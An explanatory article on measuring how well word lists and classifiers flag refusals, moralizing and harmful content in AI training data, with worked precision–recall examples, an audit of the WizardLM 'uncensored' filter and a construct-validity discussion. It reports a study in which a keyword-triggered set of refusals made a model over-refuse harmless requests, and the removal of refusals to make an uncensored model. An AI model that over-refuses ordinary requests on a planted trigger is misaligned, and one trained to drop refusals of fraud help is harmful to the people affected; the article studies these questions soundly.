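# How well keyword and classifier filters find refusals, moralizing and harmful content in AI training data

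## What the filters do and what they are compared with

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learns to write from very large collections of text. The people who assemble these collections rarely want to keep everything, so they run filters, which are automatic rules that flag a text when it seems to contain unwanted content such as racial abuse, pornography or a chatbot's refusal to answer a question. Often they then take out the flagged texts, which splits the collection into a removed set and a kept set. To check whether the filter flagged the right texts, someone has to read a good number of them and compare their own judgments with the filter's.

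### Two kinds of training data

The first and largest stage of training is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next bit of text across a huge general collection, most of it web pages. The Allen Institute for AI published the full make-up of this collection for its Olmo 3 models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) lists 5.93 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), of which 76.1% come from 3.15 billion documents in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. A person reading one of these documents a minute, without sleep, would need about 6,000 years, so machines do the sorting and people check only samples.

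Fine-tuning then turns the text predictor into an assistant, using two kinds of much smaller datasets. Instruction data pair each request with a response for the model to imitate, while preference data pair each request with two responses, one marked as better. The instruction set for one Olmo 3 model held about 2.27 million examples, and the preference sets for the family ranged from 150,000 to 260,000 pairs. Human annotators write some of this data and other language models generate the rest, so a new model can learn an older model's refusals.

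In web text, people mostly look for harmful content, such as hate speech, explicit sexual material and dangerous instructions. Refusals and moralizing are mainly a concern in fine-tuning data, where every text is a response to a request.

### Why people look for these texts

von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues (2024), in *Cannot or Should Not?*, define a refusal as a response in which the model partly or completely declines to do what the user asked. They separate refusals on principle (the model should not help with a fraud) from refusals for want of ability (the model cannot draw a picture), and they argue that refusals in fine-tuning data strongly affect both a model's safety and its tendency to make things up.

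A small number of refusals in the training data can change a model's behaviour. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) trained a model on 256 harmful requests with their responses, adding a refusal statement only to the 51 or so whose request contained a chosen keyword. The model then complied less often with harmless requests that looked harmful if they contained the same keyword, while its behaviour on other requests hardly changed.

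Moralizing means appealing to moral values to press a demand or judgement on the reader, not just using moral words. It often accompanies refusal. Von Recum and colleagues found appeals to ethics in many of the responses they collected, mostly alongside another reason for declining, and left them out of their list of refusal types because the overlap was too great. Refusing and moralizing are both safety behaviours, meaning response patterns linked to training that is supposed to make a model safe. Harmful content is a separate target, so a filter built to find safety behaviours may not find harmful content, and vice versa.

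Filters are most often used to remove content. The Olmo team blocked web addresses known for spam and adult content, and dropped chats tagged as unsafe from a set of real user conversations. The same team also added about 90,000 examples from safety datasets to its instruction data, roughly 4% of the total. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes another model, whose developers used rules to remove "harmful content" from its fine-tuning data. Some people filter out safety behaviours too. WizardLM, a public instruction dataset, also circulates in a version where someone used a word list to remove refusals and moralizing.

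How well filtering works seems to depend on what it targets. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that filtering out text related to biological threats produced models that lacked the dangerous knowledge and resisted later attempts to add it. The paper says filtering has worked less well against toxic language and willingness to help with harmful requests, and it repeats a guess that models may need some exposure to harmful behaviour to avoid it.

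Other researchers use filters only to count refusals. *Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection* (2025) counted the model answers that contained phrases such as "don't know", "can't" or "unable", to check that refusals did not dominate a category meant for false statements. Reading some of the matches showed that the counts were slightly too high. One answer had matched because it was about the song *Can't Hold Me Down*.

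A third use is retrieval, where the goal is to collect the flagged texts. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of the Columbia Convening, suggests using classifiers to pick adversarial prompts out of user logs for new test and training sets. Altemir Marinas, Kucherenko and Kucharavy (2025), in *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb*, built a search engine over more than 1.5 terabytes of web text in four languages and queried it with lists of slurs. On a separate English collection, they also searched for phrases typical of misinformation. A search for "vaccines cause autism" returned pages that make the claim, along with a parenting site that denies it and a blog that poses the question and answers "No". A researcher reading the results can set the rebuttals aside, but using the same query to delete text would remove them along with the claims.

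### One response, three results

The filters fall into two broad types. A lexical filter flags a text if it contains a word or phrase from a list. A classifier filter uses a trained model to score each text and flags it if the score passes a threshold. Both are judged against human coding, in which people label texts according to a codebook, a set of written definitions, rules and examples.

An invented case shows how they come apart. Suppose a user has asked what to do about a neighbour's barking dog, and the dataset holds this response:

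> I strongly suggest talking to him first. Going behind a neighbour's back is cowardly, and you owe him better. If the barking goes on, you could keep a log and ring the council.

A lexical filter for refusals flags the response because "I cannot" is on its list. That phrase appears on real lists, including the one in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), which also contains "as an ai" and "my purpose". A classifier filter trained on examples of refusals might give the response a score of 0.2 against a threshold of 0.5 and let it through. A human coder marks it as no refusal because the user got usable advice, but also marks it as moralizing because "cowardly" and "you owe him better" impose a moral judgment on the user.

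A classifier built to find only refusals makes no mistake when it passes over moralizing. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) makes this distinction explicit. In that study, language models were asked to edit social media posts on contested topics, and a second model identified refusals so they could be discarded. Its instructions said that anything that could itself be a post was not a refusal, however moralizing. The paper reports that this worked better than matching keywords.

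One weakness of human coding is that its results depend on the codebook. In *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), people hand-labelled 504 responses to check a keyword detector and found that everything it had flagged was a refusal. But their codebook counted requests for clarification as refusals, because the task required a one-sentence completion. The detector might have done worse on the same responses if the codebook had treated clarifying questions as ordinary conversation. This is a problem of construct validity, which is whether a measure captures the concept it is named after. Two coders using the same codebook may also disagree. Researchers usually measure their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance.

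### The four outcomes

Once people have coded a set of texts, each text falls into one of four cells. The invented example below uses a dataset of 10,000 responses, in which coders find 400 refusals and a filter flags 500 responses.

| | Coders: refusal | Coders: no refusal |
|---|---|---|
| **Filter flags it** | True positive: 300 | False positive: 200 |
| **Filter does not flag it** | False negative: 100 | True negative: 9,400 |

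The barking-dog response is a false positive for the lexical filter. A false negative would be a reply such as "Let's talk about something nicer" to a request for help with an essay on torture, because the reply declines the request without using any of the listed phrases.

Three quantities follow from the table:

- Precision is the share of flagged texts that truly show the behaviour: 300 of 500, or 60%.
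- Recall is the share of all texts showing the behaviour that the filter flags: 300 of 400, or 75%.
- Prevalence is the share of all texts in the dataset that show the behaviour: 400 of 10,000, or 4%.

Precision and recall leave out true negatives because refusals are rare, so counting every correct decision would make even a useless filter look accurate. The filter here classifies about 9,700 of 10,000 texts correctly, or 97%, but a filter that never flagged anything would still be right about 96% of the time.

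Precision is easier to measure than recall because only the flagged texts need reading. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) checked by hand 67 responses that a filter had flagged as refusals and confirmed 63, a precision of 0.94. The other four were substantive answers to prompts about North Korea, hundreds of characters long, with a phrase from the filter's list somewhere in the middle. Measuring recall requires finding the refusals that the filter missed, which are scattered among the unflagged responses. In the invented dataset, a coder would have to read about 95 unflagged responses to find one missed refusal.

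### What a count leaves open

Many descriptions of training data give only the total number of texts removed or left. *Step 3.5 Flash*, for instance, reports a final dataset of 871,000 samples. A count of removed texts shows how often a rule fired, but only a comparison with coded texts can show what the rule removed.

The share of texts that a filter flags equals prevalence times recall, divided by precision. In the table, that is 4% × 0.75 ÷ 0.60, or 5%, which looks like a fair estimate of the true 4% even though two in five flags are wrong. When precision and recall are equal, the filter flags exactly as many texts as there are refusals, even if both are low. For example, a filter with 50% precision and 50% recall would flag 400 texts in this dataset, the true number of refusals, but half of the flagged texts would not be refusals.

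In practice the errors seldom cancel exactly, and phrase matching can overcount refusals for one model and undercount them for another. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) compares phrase matching with judged outcomes. For OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, phrase matching gave a refusal rate of 32.8%, against a judged 20.9%, because the model often opens with a refusal phrase and then answers anyway. For Anthropic's Opus 5 it gave 7.0%, against a judged 11.5%, because that model declines in a conversational tone. GPT-5 mini therefore appears to refuse nearly five times as often as Opus 5 under phrase matching, but less than twice as often under the judgements. If the judgements are correct, the filter's precision is at most 64% on GPT-5 mini and its recall is at most 61% on Opus 5.

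The same doubt applies to any comparison that relies only on matching phrases. The phrase list in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* flagged 633 answers to medical questions from one Llama model, but only 50 from a version of it trained to sound warm. The warm version may have refused less often, but it may also have refused in gentler words that were not on the list, and the counts cannot distinguish between these explanations.

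Sometimes the number of documents a filter removes doesn't show how much harmful content the collection contains. *Apertus* (2025) describes scoring web documents with toxicity classifiers and removing the 5% with the highest scores in each language. This rule would remove the same share from a collection of recipes as from an archive of hate forums.

Filters with similar counts can also remove very different text. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, ran several published filters over the same samples of Common Crawl. Two classifiers designed to find harmful language flagged 2,155 and 2,649 sentences, but only 35.8% of the second group also appeared in the first. The five terms that most often triggered a lexicon of racist and misogynist abuse included "slave" and "married to".

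The most direct comparison of filters with human readers so far is *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026). The study applied two word lists and two classifiers to Common Crawl sentences that mention gender or regional origin, and together they flagged 72,659 sentences. Two linguistics students read a subset of 500 sentences and decided whether they would remove each one. They would have kept 88.5% of those the filters had flagged. For example, one classifier flagged a sentence about scraping a wart to look at the blood clots inside, but a student wanted to keep it as health information.

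The researchers chose the 500 sentences to over-represent cases on which the automatic systems disagreed, which are presumably harder than average, so 11.5% should not be read as the filters' precision. The two students also agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.46. They judged whether each sentence should be removed, and a reader can find a sentence offensive and still think it belongs in the data. Estimating precision would require a random sample of the 72,659 flagged sentences, coded against a definition of the harm that each filter was built to find.

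## How word lists and classifiers decide what to flag

Two people can run the same word list over the same texts and remove different things, because the list doesn't specify how to search. *badwords*, a public list of English profanities, is available as a plain list, a lookup table and a ready-made search pattern. Anyone who uses the plain list still has to decide how much text to search at a time, whether to ignore capitalization, whether to count matches inside longer words, and what to do with a text that matches.

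### From list to deletion

A filter can check single sentences, responses, whole conversations or web documents, and longer texts are more likely to contain a listed word by accident. If one harmless sentence in a hundred contains a listed word, a filter that checks single sentences wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. Assuming the matches are independent, a filter that checks whole texts wrongly flags about 10% of harmless ten-sentence responses and about 63% of harmless hundred-sentence documents (1 − 0.99^100).

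Requiring more than one match reduces false positives. The blocklist in *Deep Ignorance* flags a document only if it contains two or more listed terms. If two sentences had to match in the example above, the filter would flag 26% of the long documents instead of 63%. A filter can also search only where the behaviour usually appears. *Refuse without Refusal* used a phrase list to find responses that begin with a refusal. This avoids flagging an answer with "I cannot" in its fifth paragraph, but it would miss a refusal that opens with a friendly remark.

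A computer treats "LGBT" and "lgbt" as different strings, so most programmers convert everything to lower case before searching. This also merges a few pairs of words with different meanings, such as "AIDS" and "aids".

The best-known fault is the Scunthorpe problem, in which a filter flags a harmless word because it contains a listed one. It is named after an English town whose name contains an obscene word. According to *badwords*, filters of its kind are prone to this problem. The usual fix is to require a word boundary (a space, a punctuation mark or the edge of the text) on both sides of a match. But this also blocks some wanted matches, such as "bias" in "biased", so the list needs every form of the word.

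The damage from an error depends on what the filter does when it finds a match. The filter behind C4, a cleaned collection of web pages from Google, deletes a whole page for a single listed word. The English part of C4 takes up 305 gigabytes with the filter and 380 without it, so the rule removed about a fifth of the text. *FLUX* (2026), which describes a system for cleaning web text, favors removing the offending lines and keeping the rest of the page. The paper acknowledges that deleting whole documents makes a filter more precise, but objects that it also discards good writing on messy pages. Removing lines is harder to defend in fine-tuning data, where a response missing its second sentence may no longer make sense.

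Researchers who test models also act on matches, and what they do with them can change what the test measures. *Assessing LLM Reliability on Temporally Recent Open-Domain Questions* (2026) searched model answers for phrases such as "as an AI" and "I don't have" and dropped the questions that produced them, leaving 11,515 of 15,000. The dropped questions mostly asked about personal experiences, emotions or physical sensations, so the filter narrowed the test's subject matter as well as removing refusals. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* discarded flagged answers in three of its tasks, but in the fourth, on disinformation, it kept them and marked them correct.

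### The WizardLM filter of 2023

The filtered version of WizardLM is the best-documented case of using a word list to remove safety behaviours from training data. WizardLM's developers had fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA model on 70,000 instruction-response pairs generated with OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo, so the dataset included that model's refusals. Another developer then retrained the model, under the name WizardLM-13B-Uncensored, on a reduced dataset of 54,974 pairs. According to its description, the reduced set left out responses that contained "alignment / moralizing", so that people could add whatever alignment they liked separately. The smaller file has "unfiltered" in its name, which presumably refers to the model's answers rather than the data.

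In May 2023, the programmer Simon Willison compared the two files to find which rows had been removed, in *Comparing two training datasets using sqlite-utils*. Willison loaded them into a database, computed a short fingerprint of every instruction, and listed the rows of the larger file whose fingerprints did not appear in the smaller one. The list had 15,026 rows, or 21.5% of the dataset. This is exactly the difference in size between the two files, which suggests that the smaller file was made by removing rows from the larger one without adding any.

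Willison then drew rows from the removed set ten at a time and soon found some that seemed to have been removed by accident. In one, the instruction asks for the most frequent digit in "a given text" but supplies no text, and the response apologizes and asks for it. Some codebooks might count this as a refusal, but it isn't moralizing, and training on such examples teaches a model to ask for missing input. Willison wondered whether the filter simply dropped every response containing "sorry", and then found the script, which was a long list of strings with "I'm sorry," among them.

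The audit shows that the filter removed some ordinary requests for missing input, but Willison printed only one such row and did not count the others.

### What the list contains

Willison quotes ten entries from the script, including "respectful", "morally", "I'm an" and "my purpose". All ten appear consecutively and in the same order in a longer public filtering script, so the two lists are almost certainly related. The longer list has 224 entries of roughly four kinds. The harmless texts in the last column are invented.

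| Kind of entry | Examples | A harmless text that matches |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal phrases | "I cannot", "I'm sorry,", "unable to offer assistance" | A condolence letter that begins "I'm sorry, Ruth" |
| Moral words | "ethical", "morally", "respectful", "harmful" | Advice on insects harmful to roses |
| Topic words | "feminism", "capitalism", "transgender", "domestic violence" | A school summary of how capitalism spread |
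| Unrelated strings | "September 2021", "regulations", "keep in mind" | A guide to building regulations |

The refusal phrases do occur in refusals, but the topic words match any text on a subject. The filter therefore removes a neutral paragraph on the history of feminism along with a moralizing lecture on it, and a model trained on the remaining data has fewer examples of how to discuss feminism. One of the odder entries, "September 2021", comes straight after "my knowledge cut off" and is the date when the training data of OpenAI's model ended. It was probably included to catch sentences in which the model apologized for not knowing recent events, but it also matches accounts of things that happened that month.

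Other entries, such as "and ethical sourcing" and "had an ethical system", seem to have been copied from individual responses. They have no effect, because the script flags any response that contains a listed string anywhere, and "ethical" is also on the list. That one word makes seventeen longer entries redundant. Someone skimming the list might take it for a set of narrow phrases and miss the few short words that account for most of the flags.

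The script ignores word boundaries, so "diversity" matches "biodiversity" and the script removes a response about rainforests. "Bias" matches "unbiased" and the name Tobias. The entry "I'm an" was presumably meant to catch "I'm an AI", which has its own entry. It also flags stories in which a character says "I'm an orphan" or "I'm anxious".

The script is also case-sensitive, which makes it miss text it should flag. The entry "lgbt" doesn't match "LGBT", the usual spelling, and "communist" doesn't match "the Communist Party". The author seems to have noticed the problem in places, since the list has both "It is important to" and "it is important to". The list also lets through "I can't help with that", a plain refusal, because it contains "I cannot" but its only entry with "can't" is "can't provide".

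Finally, the script skips any line it cannot read as valid data, even if the line matches no word on the list. The output can therefore be missing more rows than the list matched.

The ten shared entries apply to the filter that cut WizardLM, and they are enough to remove the apology for missing text and probably the orphan's line. It is less certain that the rest applies. Willison does not quote the matching code, so the original may have handled capitals differently, and "feminism", "diversity" and "September 2021" are not among the ten. The scripts also cannot be identical unless someone converted the data first, because the longer one reads one record per line and the WizardLM files are JSON arrays, which wrap all the records in a single structure.

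Better matching rules would fix only some of these errors. Matching whole words would prevent the false matches in the rainforest and Tobias examples, and ignoring capitalization would catch "LGBT". Neither change would help with the orphan or building regulations examples, where the match is exactly the string on the list and only the surrounding text shows that it is harmless. Developers later built separate classifiers for refusals and for moralizing, partly in response to lists like this one.

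### Why people choose keywords badly

There is experimental evidence that almost anyone, not just a careless author, would write a poor keyword list. In *Computer-Assisted Keyword and Document Set Discovery from Unstructured Text*, King, Lam and Roberts (2017) gave 43 people, mostly political science students at a selective college, a task much like the filter author's. The instructions described a set of 10,000 Twitter posts containing the word "healthcare", from the time of the US Supreme Court's decision on the health law known as Obamacare. Participants had to list keywords that would select the posts about the law and exclude the rest, and they could look at a sample of the posts as they worked.

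The median participant listed eight words. The 43 participants listed 149 different words in total, and 66% of those appeared on only one person's list. The researchers repeated the task with posts about the Boston Marathon bombings, where the median list had seven words and 59% of the words appeared on only one person's list. No two participants wrote the same list.

The participants left out words they knew. Nearly every word on the combined lists is obviously related to its topic once one reads it. King and colleagues conclude that people recognize good keywords easily but recall them poorly, and they connect this with part-list cuing, a finding from memory research. Hearing one word from a set helps a person think of others, but hearing more than a few makes the rest harder to recall. If that is right, writing the first dozen entries of a blocklist makes it harder to think of the next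 dozen.

Small differences between lists can reverse a conclusion. The researchers collected posts with each of the 43 Boston lists and measured how positive or negative each collection was on average. Some collections suggested that public feeling after the bombings was very negative, while others suggested it was fairly positive because their lists happened to include words of solidarity. An auditor who counts moralizing with a home-made list could likewise reach a conclusion that depends on which words the list happens to include.

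How well the result applies to model responses probably depends on the behaviour. A single chatbot tends to refuse in a few stock sentences, so a short list may catch most of its refusals. Moralizing has no stock sentence, and its wording is closer to the open-ended vocabulary of the Obamacare posts. Wording also changes over time. Many people in Boston switched from the tag #BostonBombings to #BostonStrong, and anyone following only the first tag lost track of the conversation. Phrase lists for chatbots similarly become outdated when a new model refuses in different words.

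As a remedy, King and colleagues propose a program that suggests words, from which a person picks the useful ones. The program starts with a set of texts known to be about the topic and trains classifiers to tell them apart from a larger, mixed collection. Texts in the mixed collection that the classifiers misclassify as part of the first set are likely to be about the topic too. The program then ranks the words that distinguish these texts from the rest of the mixed collection.

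Some filter builders now take their keywords from existing text instead of relying on people's recall. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) listed the responses that each model repeated most often, checked by hand which were refusals, and took keywords from those. *Deep Ignorance* used a language model to extract technical terms from 15,231 scientific papers related to biological threats, and then to judge whether each term was relevant on its own. It kept only terms for which at least 40% of the occurrences were in those papers and not in general biology papers. The resulting 6,178 terms still include "bioinformatics" and "microcephaly", which also appear in plenty of harmless writing. The *Deep Ignorance* team could accept this because a second filter would check the matches.

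### How a classifier reaches a decision

A classifier filter learns from labelled examples which features of a text go with which label, then uses those features to score new texts.

The labels in a classifier's training data determine what its score measures. *WanJuan-CC* (2024), a paper on an English web dataset, describes a toxicity classifier trained on public comments with six labels: toxic, severely toxic, obscene, threat, insult and identity hate. The developers merged the labels, so a comment with any of them counted as toxic. The classifier therefore learned to put a swear word and a death threat in the same class, and adjusting the threshold cannot separate them.

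In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to score how unsafe web pages were, from 0 (safe) to 5 (highly unsafe). Under their written rubric, a mild "damn" earns 1 point and hate speech or violent threats earn 5. They then trained smaller, cheaper models to reproduce the scores. Since most web pages score 0, a model could be right nearly all the time by giving every page a 0. To prevent this, the researchers gave extra weight in training to pages that scored above 0, a hundred times as much in the larger models. They chose this weighting to increase recall, and it makes a classifier more likely to label a page unsafe. Long pages were scored in pieces, and each page received the score of its highest-scoring piece, so here too longer pages are more likely to be flagged.

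Lowering a threshold can only add flagged texts, so recall rises or stays the same. Precision usually falls, because the newly flagged texts are those with lower scores. The right threshold therefore depends on which errors are worse. On a scale from 0 to 1, *Deep Ignorance* used a threshold of 0.0105, which removed about 5% of the documents in the last part of pretraining, because deleting too much was considered better than letting dangerous text through. The same threshold can give different results with another classifier, since different training would spread the same texts over different scores.

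Published results at different thresholds are not always comparable, because changing the threshold can also change which pages count as unsafe. One of the classifiers that Maini and colleagues tested found 77% of unsafe pages with the threshold at 1 and 68% with it at 3. But they applied the threshold to GPT-4o-mini's labels as well as to the classifier's scores, so at 3 the pages labelled 1 or 2 no longer counted as unsafe. Both figures also measure agreement with GPT-4o-mini, not with human coders.

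Classifiers can use context, which the orphan and building regulations examples required, but they make stranger mistakes. In the same study, Llama 3.1-8B, a small language model from Meta, gave a score of 4 to an article about a student's home-made robotic sunglasses. The article opens with a joke about the Earth ending in a ball of fire, and the model's output cited self-harm and "potential radiation exposure" as the reason for the score. When a word list flags a text wrongly, its author can find the entry responsible and delete it, an advantage that King and colleagues also point out. A classifier has no such entry, so its developers have to add training examples or move the threshold, and either may change decisions on thousands of other texts.

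### Combining lists and classifiers

Word lists take little compute and classifiers are better at judging context, so many projects use both. They can remove a text only if both filters flag it, or remove it if either one does. The second rule catches more unwanted text but also removes more acceptable text by mistake.

In an invented dataset of 100,000 responses, 1,000 are refusals. The word list finds 900 of them and wrongly flags 1,100 other responses. The classifier finds 80% of the refusals the list found and 80% of those it missed. It also wrongly flags 990 other responses, 110 of which the list also wrongly flags.

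| Rule | Refusals flagged | Other responses flagged | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list alone | 900 | 1,100 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| Classifier alone | 800 | 990 | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| Both must flag | 720 | 110 | 0.72 | 0.87 |
| Either may flag | 980 | 1,980 | 0.98 | 0.33 |

When the classifier checks only the texts that the word list has flagged, the recall of the pair is the product of the two stages' recalls. If the list has a recall of 0.9 and the classifier 0.8, the combined recall is 0.72. Out of 1,000 refusals, the pair misses 280, and 100 of those never reach the classifier. Lowering the classifier's threshold cannot recover those 100, so the combined recall cannot exceed 0.90. The product is exact only if the classifier's 0.8 was measured on refusals that the list had flagged. If it was measured on all refusals, the combined recall could be anywhere from 0.70, if the two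 filters miss entirely different refusals, to 0.80, if the classifier finds only refusals that the list also finds.

*Deep Ignorance* used this kind of sequence for the last part of pretraining. The blocklist flagged 9.36% of documents, and the classifier checked those and cleared nearly half, so the team removed 4.96% of all documents. The main advantage is that it saves computation, since the classifier can skip the nine in ten documents that the blocklist doesn't flag. Even running both stages over all the pretraining data would have added less than 1% to the computation needed to train the model.

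Such a system depends on the recall of its first stage, which the paper puts at 98%. But most of the test documents were scientific papers like those that had supplied the blocklist's terms, or rewritten versions of them. A second test added ordinary web pages, but only ones the blocklist had already flagged, so it could not count dangerous web pages without the listed terms as misses. Recall rose slightly, from 98.02% to 98.21%, as it would if the blocklist had flagged every dangerous page added. The paper concludes that the filter probably catches the vast majority of dangerous documents. That may be right for scientific papers, but the test provides little evidence about the rest of the web.

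Removing a text when either filter flags it raises recall but usually lowers precision. In the invented dataset, the classifier catches 80 refusals that the list missed and wrongly flags 880 more texts. It adds few refusals because the list has already caught most of them. Adding the classifier would raise precision only if refusals made up a larger share of the texts it alone flags than of the texts the list flags.

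*WanJuan-CC* uses a list of 36,289 words that tries to leave out those likely to delete too much. It then adds the toxicity classifier and another for pornography to catch what the list missed. Maini and colleagues similarly combined two classifiers, giving each page the higher of its two scores. With the cutoff at 1, one classifier found 77% of the unsafe pages, the other found 89%, and together they found 95%. If their misses had been independent, the pair would have found almost 98%, so the two tended to miss the same pages. But the combined score also rated more safe pages as unsafe than the first classifier did alone.

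When a filter combines a word list with a language model, the model does not always check the word list's matches. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* first used keywords, which labelled about 72% of all responses as full refusals. A language model then sorted only the remaining responses into compliance, refusal and partial refusal. Partial refusals were responses that did the task but added a disclaimer or ethical remarks. Because the model did not recheck keyword matches, a response that apologized in one of the listed phrases and then did the task would have stayed in the data as a full refusal.

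## Defining the behaviour and measuring agreement between human coders

Some definitions of refusal include a response that apologizes in a stock phrase and then does the task, while others count it as an ordinary answer. Checking a filter against human coders cannot show which definition is right, because coders apply whichever definition they are given. Psychologists faced the same problem decades ago with tests of anxiety and intelligence, and much of what they learned applies to filters.

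### Construct validity

A construct is an attribute, such as anxiety, that researchers can't observe directly and have to infer from something they can, such as answers to a questionnaire. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) explains how to defend such an inference. Its example is a test whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. That correlation is enough to justify using the test to predict sweating. To claim that the test measures proneness to anxiety, a researcher also has to rule out other explanations. For example, the test might measure academic ambition, and ambitious students might sweat more over a failed exam. Choosing between these explanations takes other evidence, such as whether people with high scores also seem tense to their friends.

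A count of responses containing "I cannot" needs justification only when someone calls it a refusal rate, because that is a claim about a construct. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, brought this distinction to computing. They call the procedure that produces the number an operationalization and complain that computer scientists often treat the operationalization as the construct itself.

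Refusal is easier to see than anxiety because coders can read the whole response. But they still have to decide what the user wanted and whether the response provides enough of it.

Most studies of filters treat the coders' labels as the truth and measure how well the filter reproduces them. Cronbach and Meehl warned that the standard of comparison may be no better than the test. In their example, researchers suspect that people who count the dots in a test drawing have a rigid personality, so they compare the dot-counting with a psychiatrist's ratings. The psychiatrist has rated one easygoing patient as rigid, partly because the patient straightened a desk blotter, which may be no better a sign of rigidity than counting dots. Human coders' ability to follow context is a good reason to trust them more than word lists, but their labels are also measurements and can contain errors.

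A measure can become more trusted than the standard that first justified it. People accepted thermometers because the readings roughly matched what felt hot or cold, and now they trust a thermometer over their sense of touch.

Messick argued in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) that validity is a property of how a score is interpreted, not of the test itself. Searching for "vaccines cause autism", for example, works for retrieving documents but not for deciding which ones to delete. Calling a filter "validated" therefore makes little sense without naming the use. Cronbach and Meehl also wanted researchers to state the degree of validity instead of declaring a test valid.

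### Four tests for a filter

Jacobs and Wallach list seven aspects of construct validity, and four of them translate readily into tests for a filter.

A filter should cover the whole concept and nothing else, which Jacobs and Wallach call content validity. Messick described how a measure can be too narrow and leave out part of the concept, or too broad and pick up unrelated things. The long public script related to the WizardLM filter fails in both ways, since it misses "I can't help with that" and flags any text that mentions feminism. Adding entries to such a list may catch more refusals but also flag more unrelated text. To check coverage, an auditor can start from the definition, list the forms that the behaviour can take (a flat no, a polite change of subject, an answer with the important part withheld), and run the filter on examples of each.

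A good filter should also agree with other measures of the same behaviour, a property called convergent validity. This agreement is stronger evidence when the measures are more different. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, reserved "validity" for agreement between very different methods and called agreement between very similar ones "reliability". Two phrase lists that both contain "I cannot" will agree largely because they share the phrase. Jacobs and Wallach give a more serious example in COMPAS, a program that scores how likely US defendants are to reoffend, using arrests to stand in for crimes. Its scores would probably match those of any other program that does the same, and the match would hide that both ignore crimes without an arrest.

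A stronger test is to compare a word list's labels with those of people who read the whole exchange. Many researchers now use a language model as the judge instead, but then they also need evidence that the model's labels are valid. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies Jacobs and Wallach's framework to language-model judges.

Campbell and Fiske added that a test can fail by correlating too highly with something else, which is a lack of discriminant validity. They cite a 1934 study in which schoolchildren rated one another's courtesy, honesty and other traits, and also took a word-association test meant to measure the same traits. The children's ratings for courtesy correlated 0.74 with their ratings for honesty, but only 0.13 with courtesy on the word test. The scores depended far more on the method than on the trait. Similarly, if a refusal list and a moralizing list both contain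 "as an AI language model", they will flag many of the same responses, and an auditor may wrongly conclude that models usually moralize when they refuse. To test for this, the auditor can check that the refusal filter flags few of the texts that coders have marked as something similar but different, such as lectures that still answer the question, apologetic letters and neutral essays on ethics.

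Finally, someone has to check the effects of using the filter. Jacobs and Wallach describe software that hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. The hospitals wanted to know patients' needs, but the software predicted their future costs. In one study, only 18% of the patients it picked were Black, because Black patients had cost less in the past than white patients with the same needs. A filter makes a similar substitution when it is meant to remove moralizing but removes text about domestic violence.

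Researchers disagree about whether the consequences of using a measure are part of its validity. Messick thought they were, and he separated harm caused by a faulty measure from harm that follows from an accurate one. A filter that deletes neutral histories of feminism is a faulty measure. If a filter removes exactly the refusals and the retrained model then helps someone commit fraud, the measurement was accurate, and the objection is to the decision to remove refusals.

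### From a concept to a codebook

The codebook by von Recum and colleagues shows how many decisions go into defining "refusal". The researchers read earlier lists of refusal types and refusals from public datasets, and arrived at 16 categories, each with an explanation and worked examples. Two of the 16 are not refusals. One is for responses that do the task, and the other is an exception for tasks such as translating a text that the user supplies. The researchers divide the other 14, which are reasons for refusing, into things a model should not do and things it cannot do.

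| Group | Category | What the user asks for in the codebook's example |
|---|---|---|
| Should not | Chain of command | The full text of a book, against the developer's instructions |
| Should not | Legal compliance | Tips for getting away with shoplifting |
| Should not | Information hazards | A way to create a dangerous virus |
| Should not | Intellectual property | The lyrics of a song |
| Should not | Privacy | An official's personal phone number |
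| Should not | "Not safe for work" | A sexually explicit story |
| Cannot | Modalities | A drawing of a cat |
| Cannot | Skill level | The product of 987654 and 123456 |
| Cannot | Knowledge cutoff | The winner of the 2025 World Series |
| Cannot | Unknown information | The color of Alexander the Great's eyes |
| Cannot | Training data limits | The exact model number of a 2016 laptop |
| Cannot | Missing context | The nearest restaurant, with no location given |
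| Cannot | Missing identity | The model's favorite color |
| Cannot | Invalid premise | The name of the Pope of Maxvorstadt |

This definition is broad. It counts a model as refusing if it asks for the user's location before recommending a restaurant, or if it explains that Maxvorstadt has no pope, which most people would call a correct answer. The WizardLM response that asks for a missing text would also count, so under this codebook the word list correctly flagged it as a refusal.

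Von Recum and colleagues' definition excludes responses that fail to do the task without openly declining it, which they regard as malfunctions. Few of the evasive replies that a filter catches would therefore count as correct detections under this codebook.

An auditor who only wants to know whether a model is overcautious would probably reject the "cannot" half of the table. Cronbach and Meehl described this kind of dispute. If one person uses "aggressiveness" to mean open assault and another includes repressed hostility, they wrote, evidence that convinces the second person that a test works will convince the first that it doesn't. More data won't settle such a disagreement. Jacobs and Wallach want researchers to state which meaning they are measuring, so that readers who prefer another can discount the results.

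The researchers could not make the categories mutually exclusive. A request for a graphic image fits both "not safe for work" and "modalities", because a text-only model should not and cannot produce it. They concluded that for nearly any set of categories, someone could invent a request that fits several, so they let coders assign more than one.

They avoided the overlap with appeals to ethics by dropping that category, so the labels don't show whether a response moralizes. If the request was for a fake ID, a one-line "I can't help with that" and a three-paragraph lecture on honesty both go under "legal compliance". Nobody can use these labels to test a filter that detects moralizing. Asking coders a separate yes-or-no question about moralizing for every response would have avoided the overlap without losing this information.

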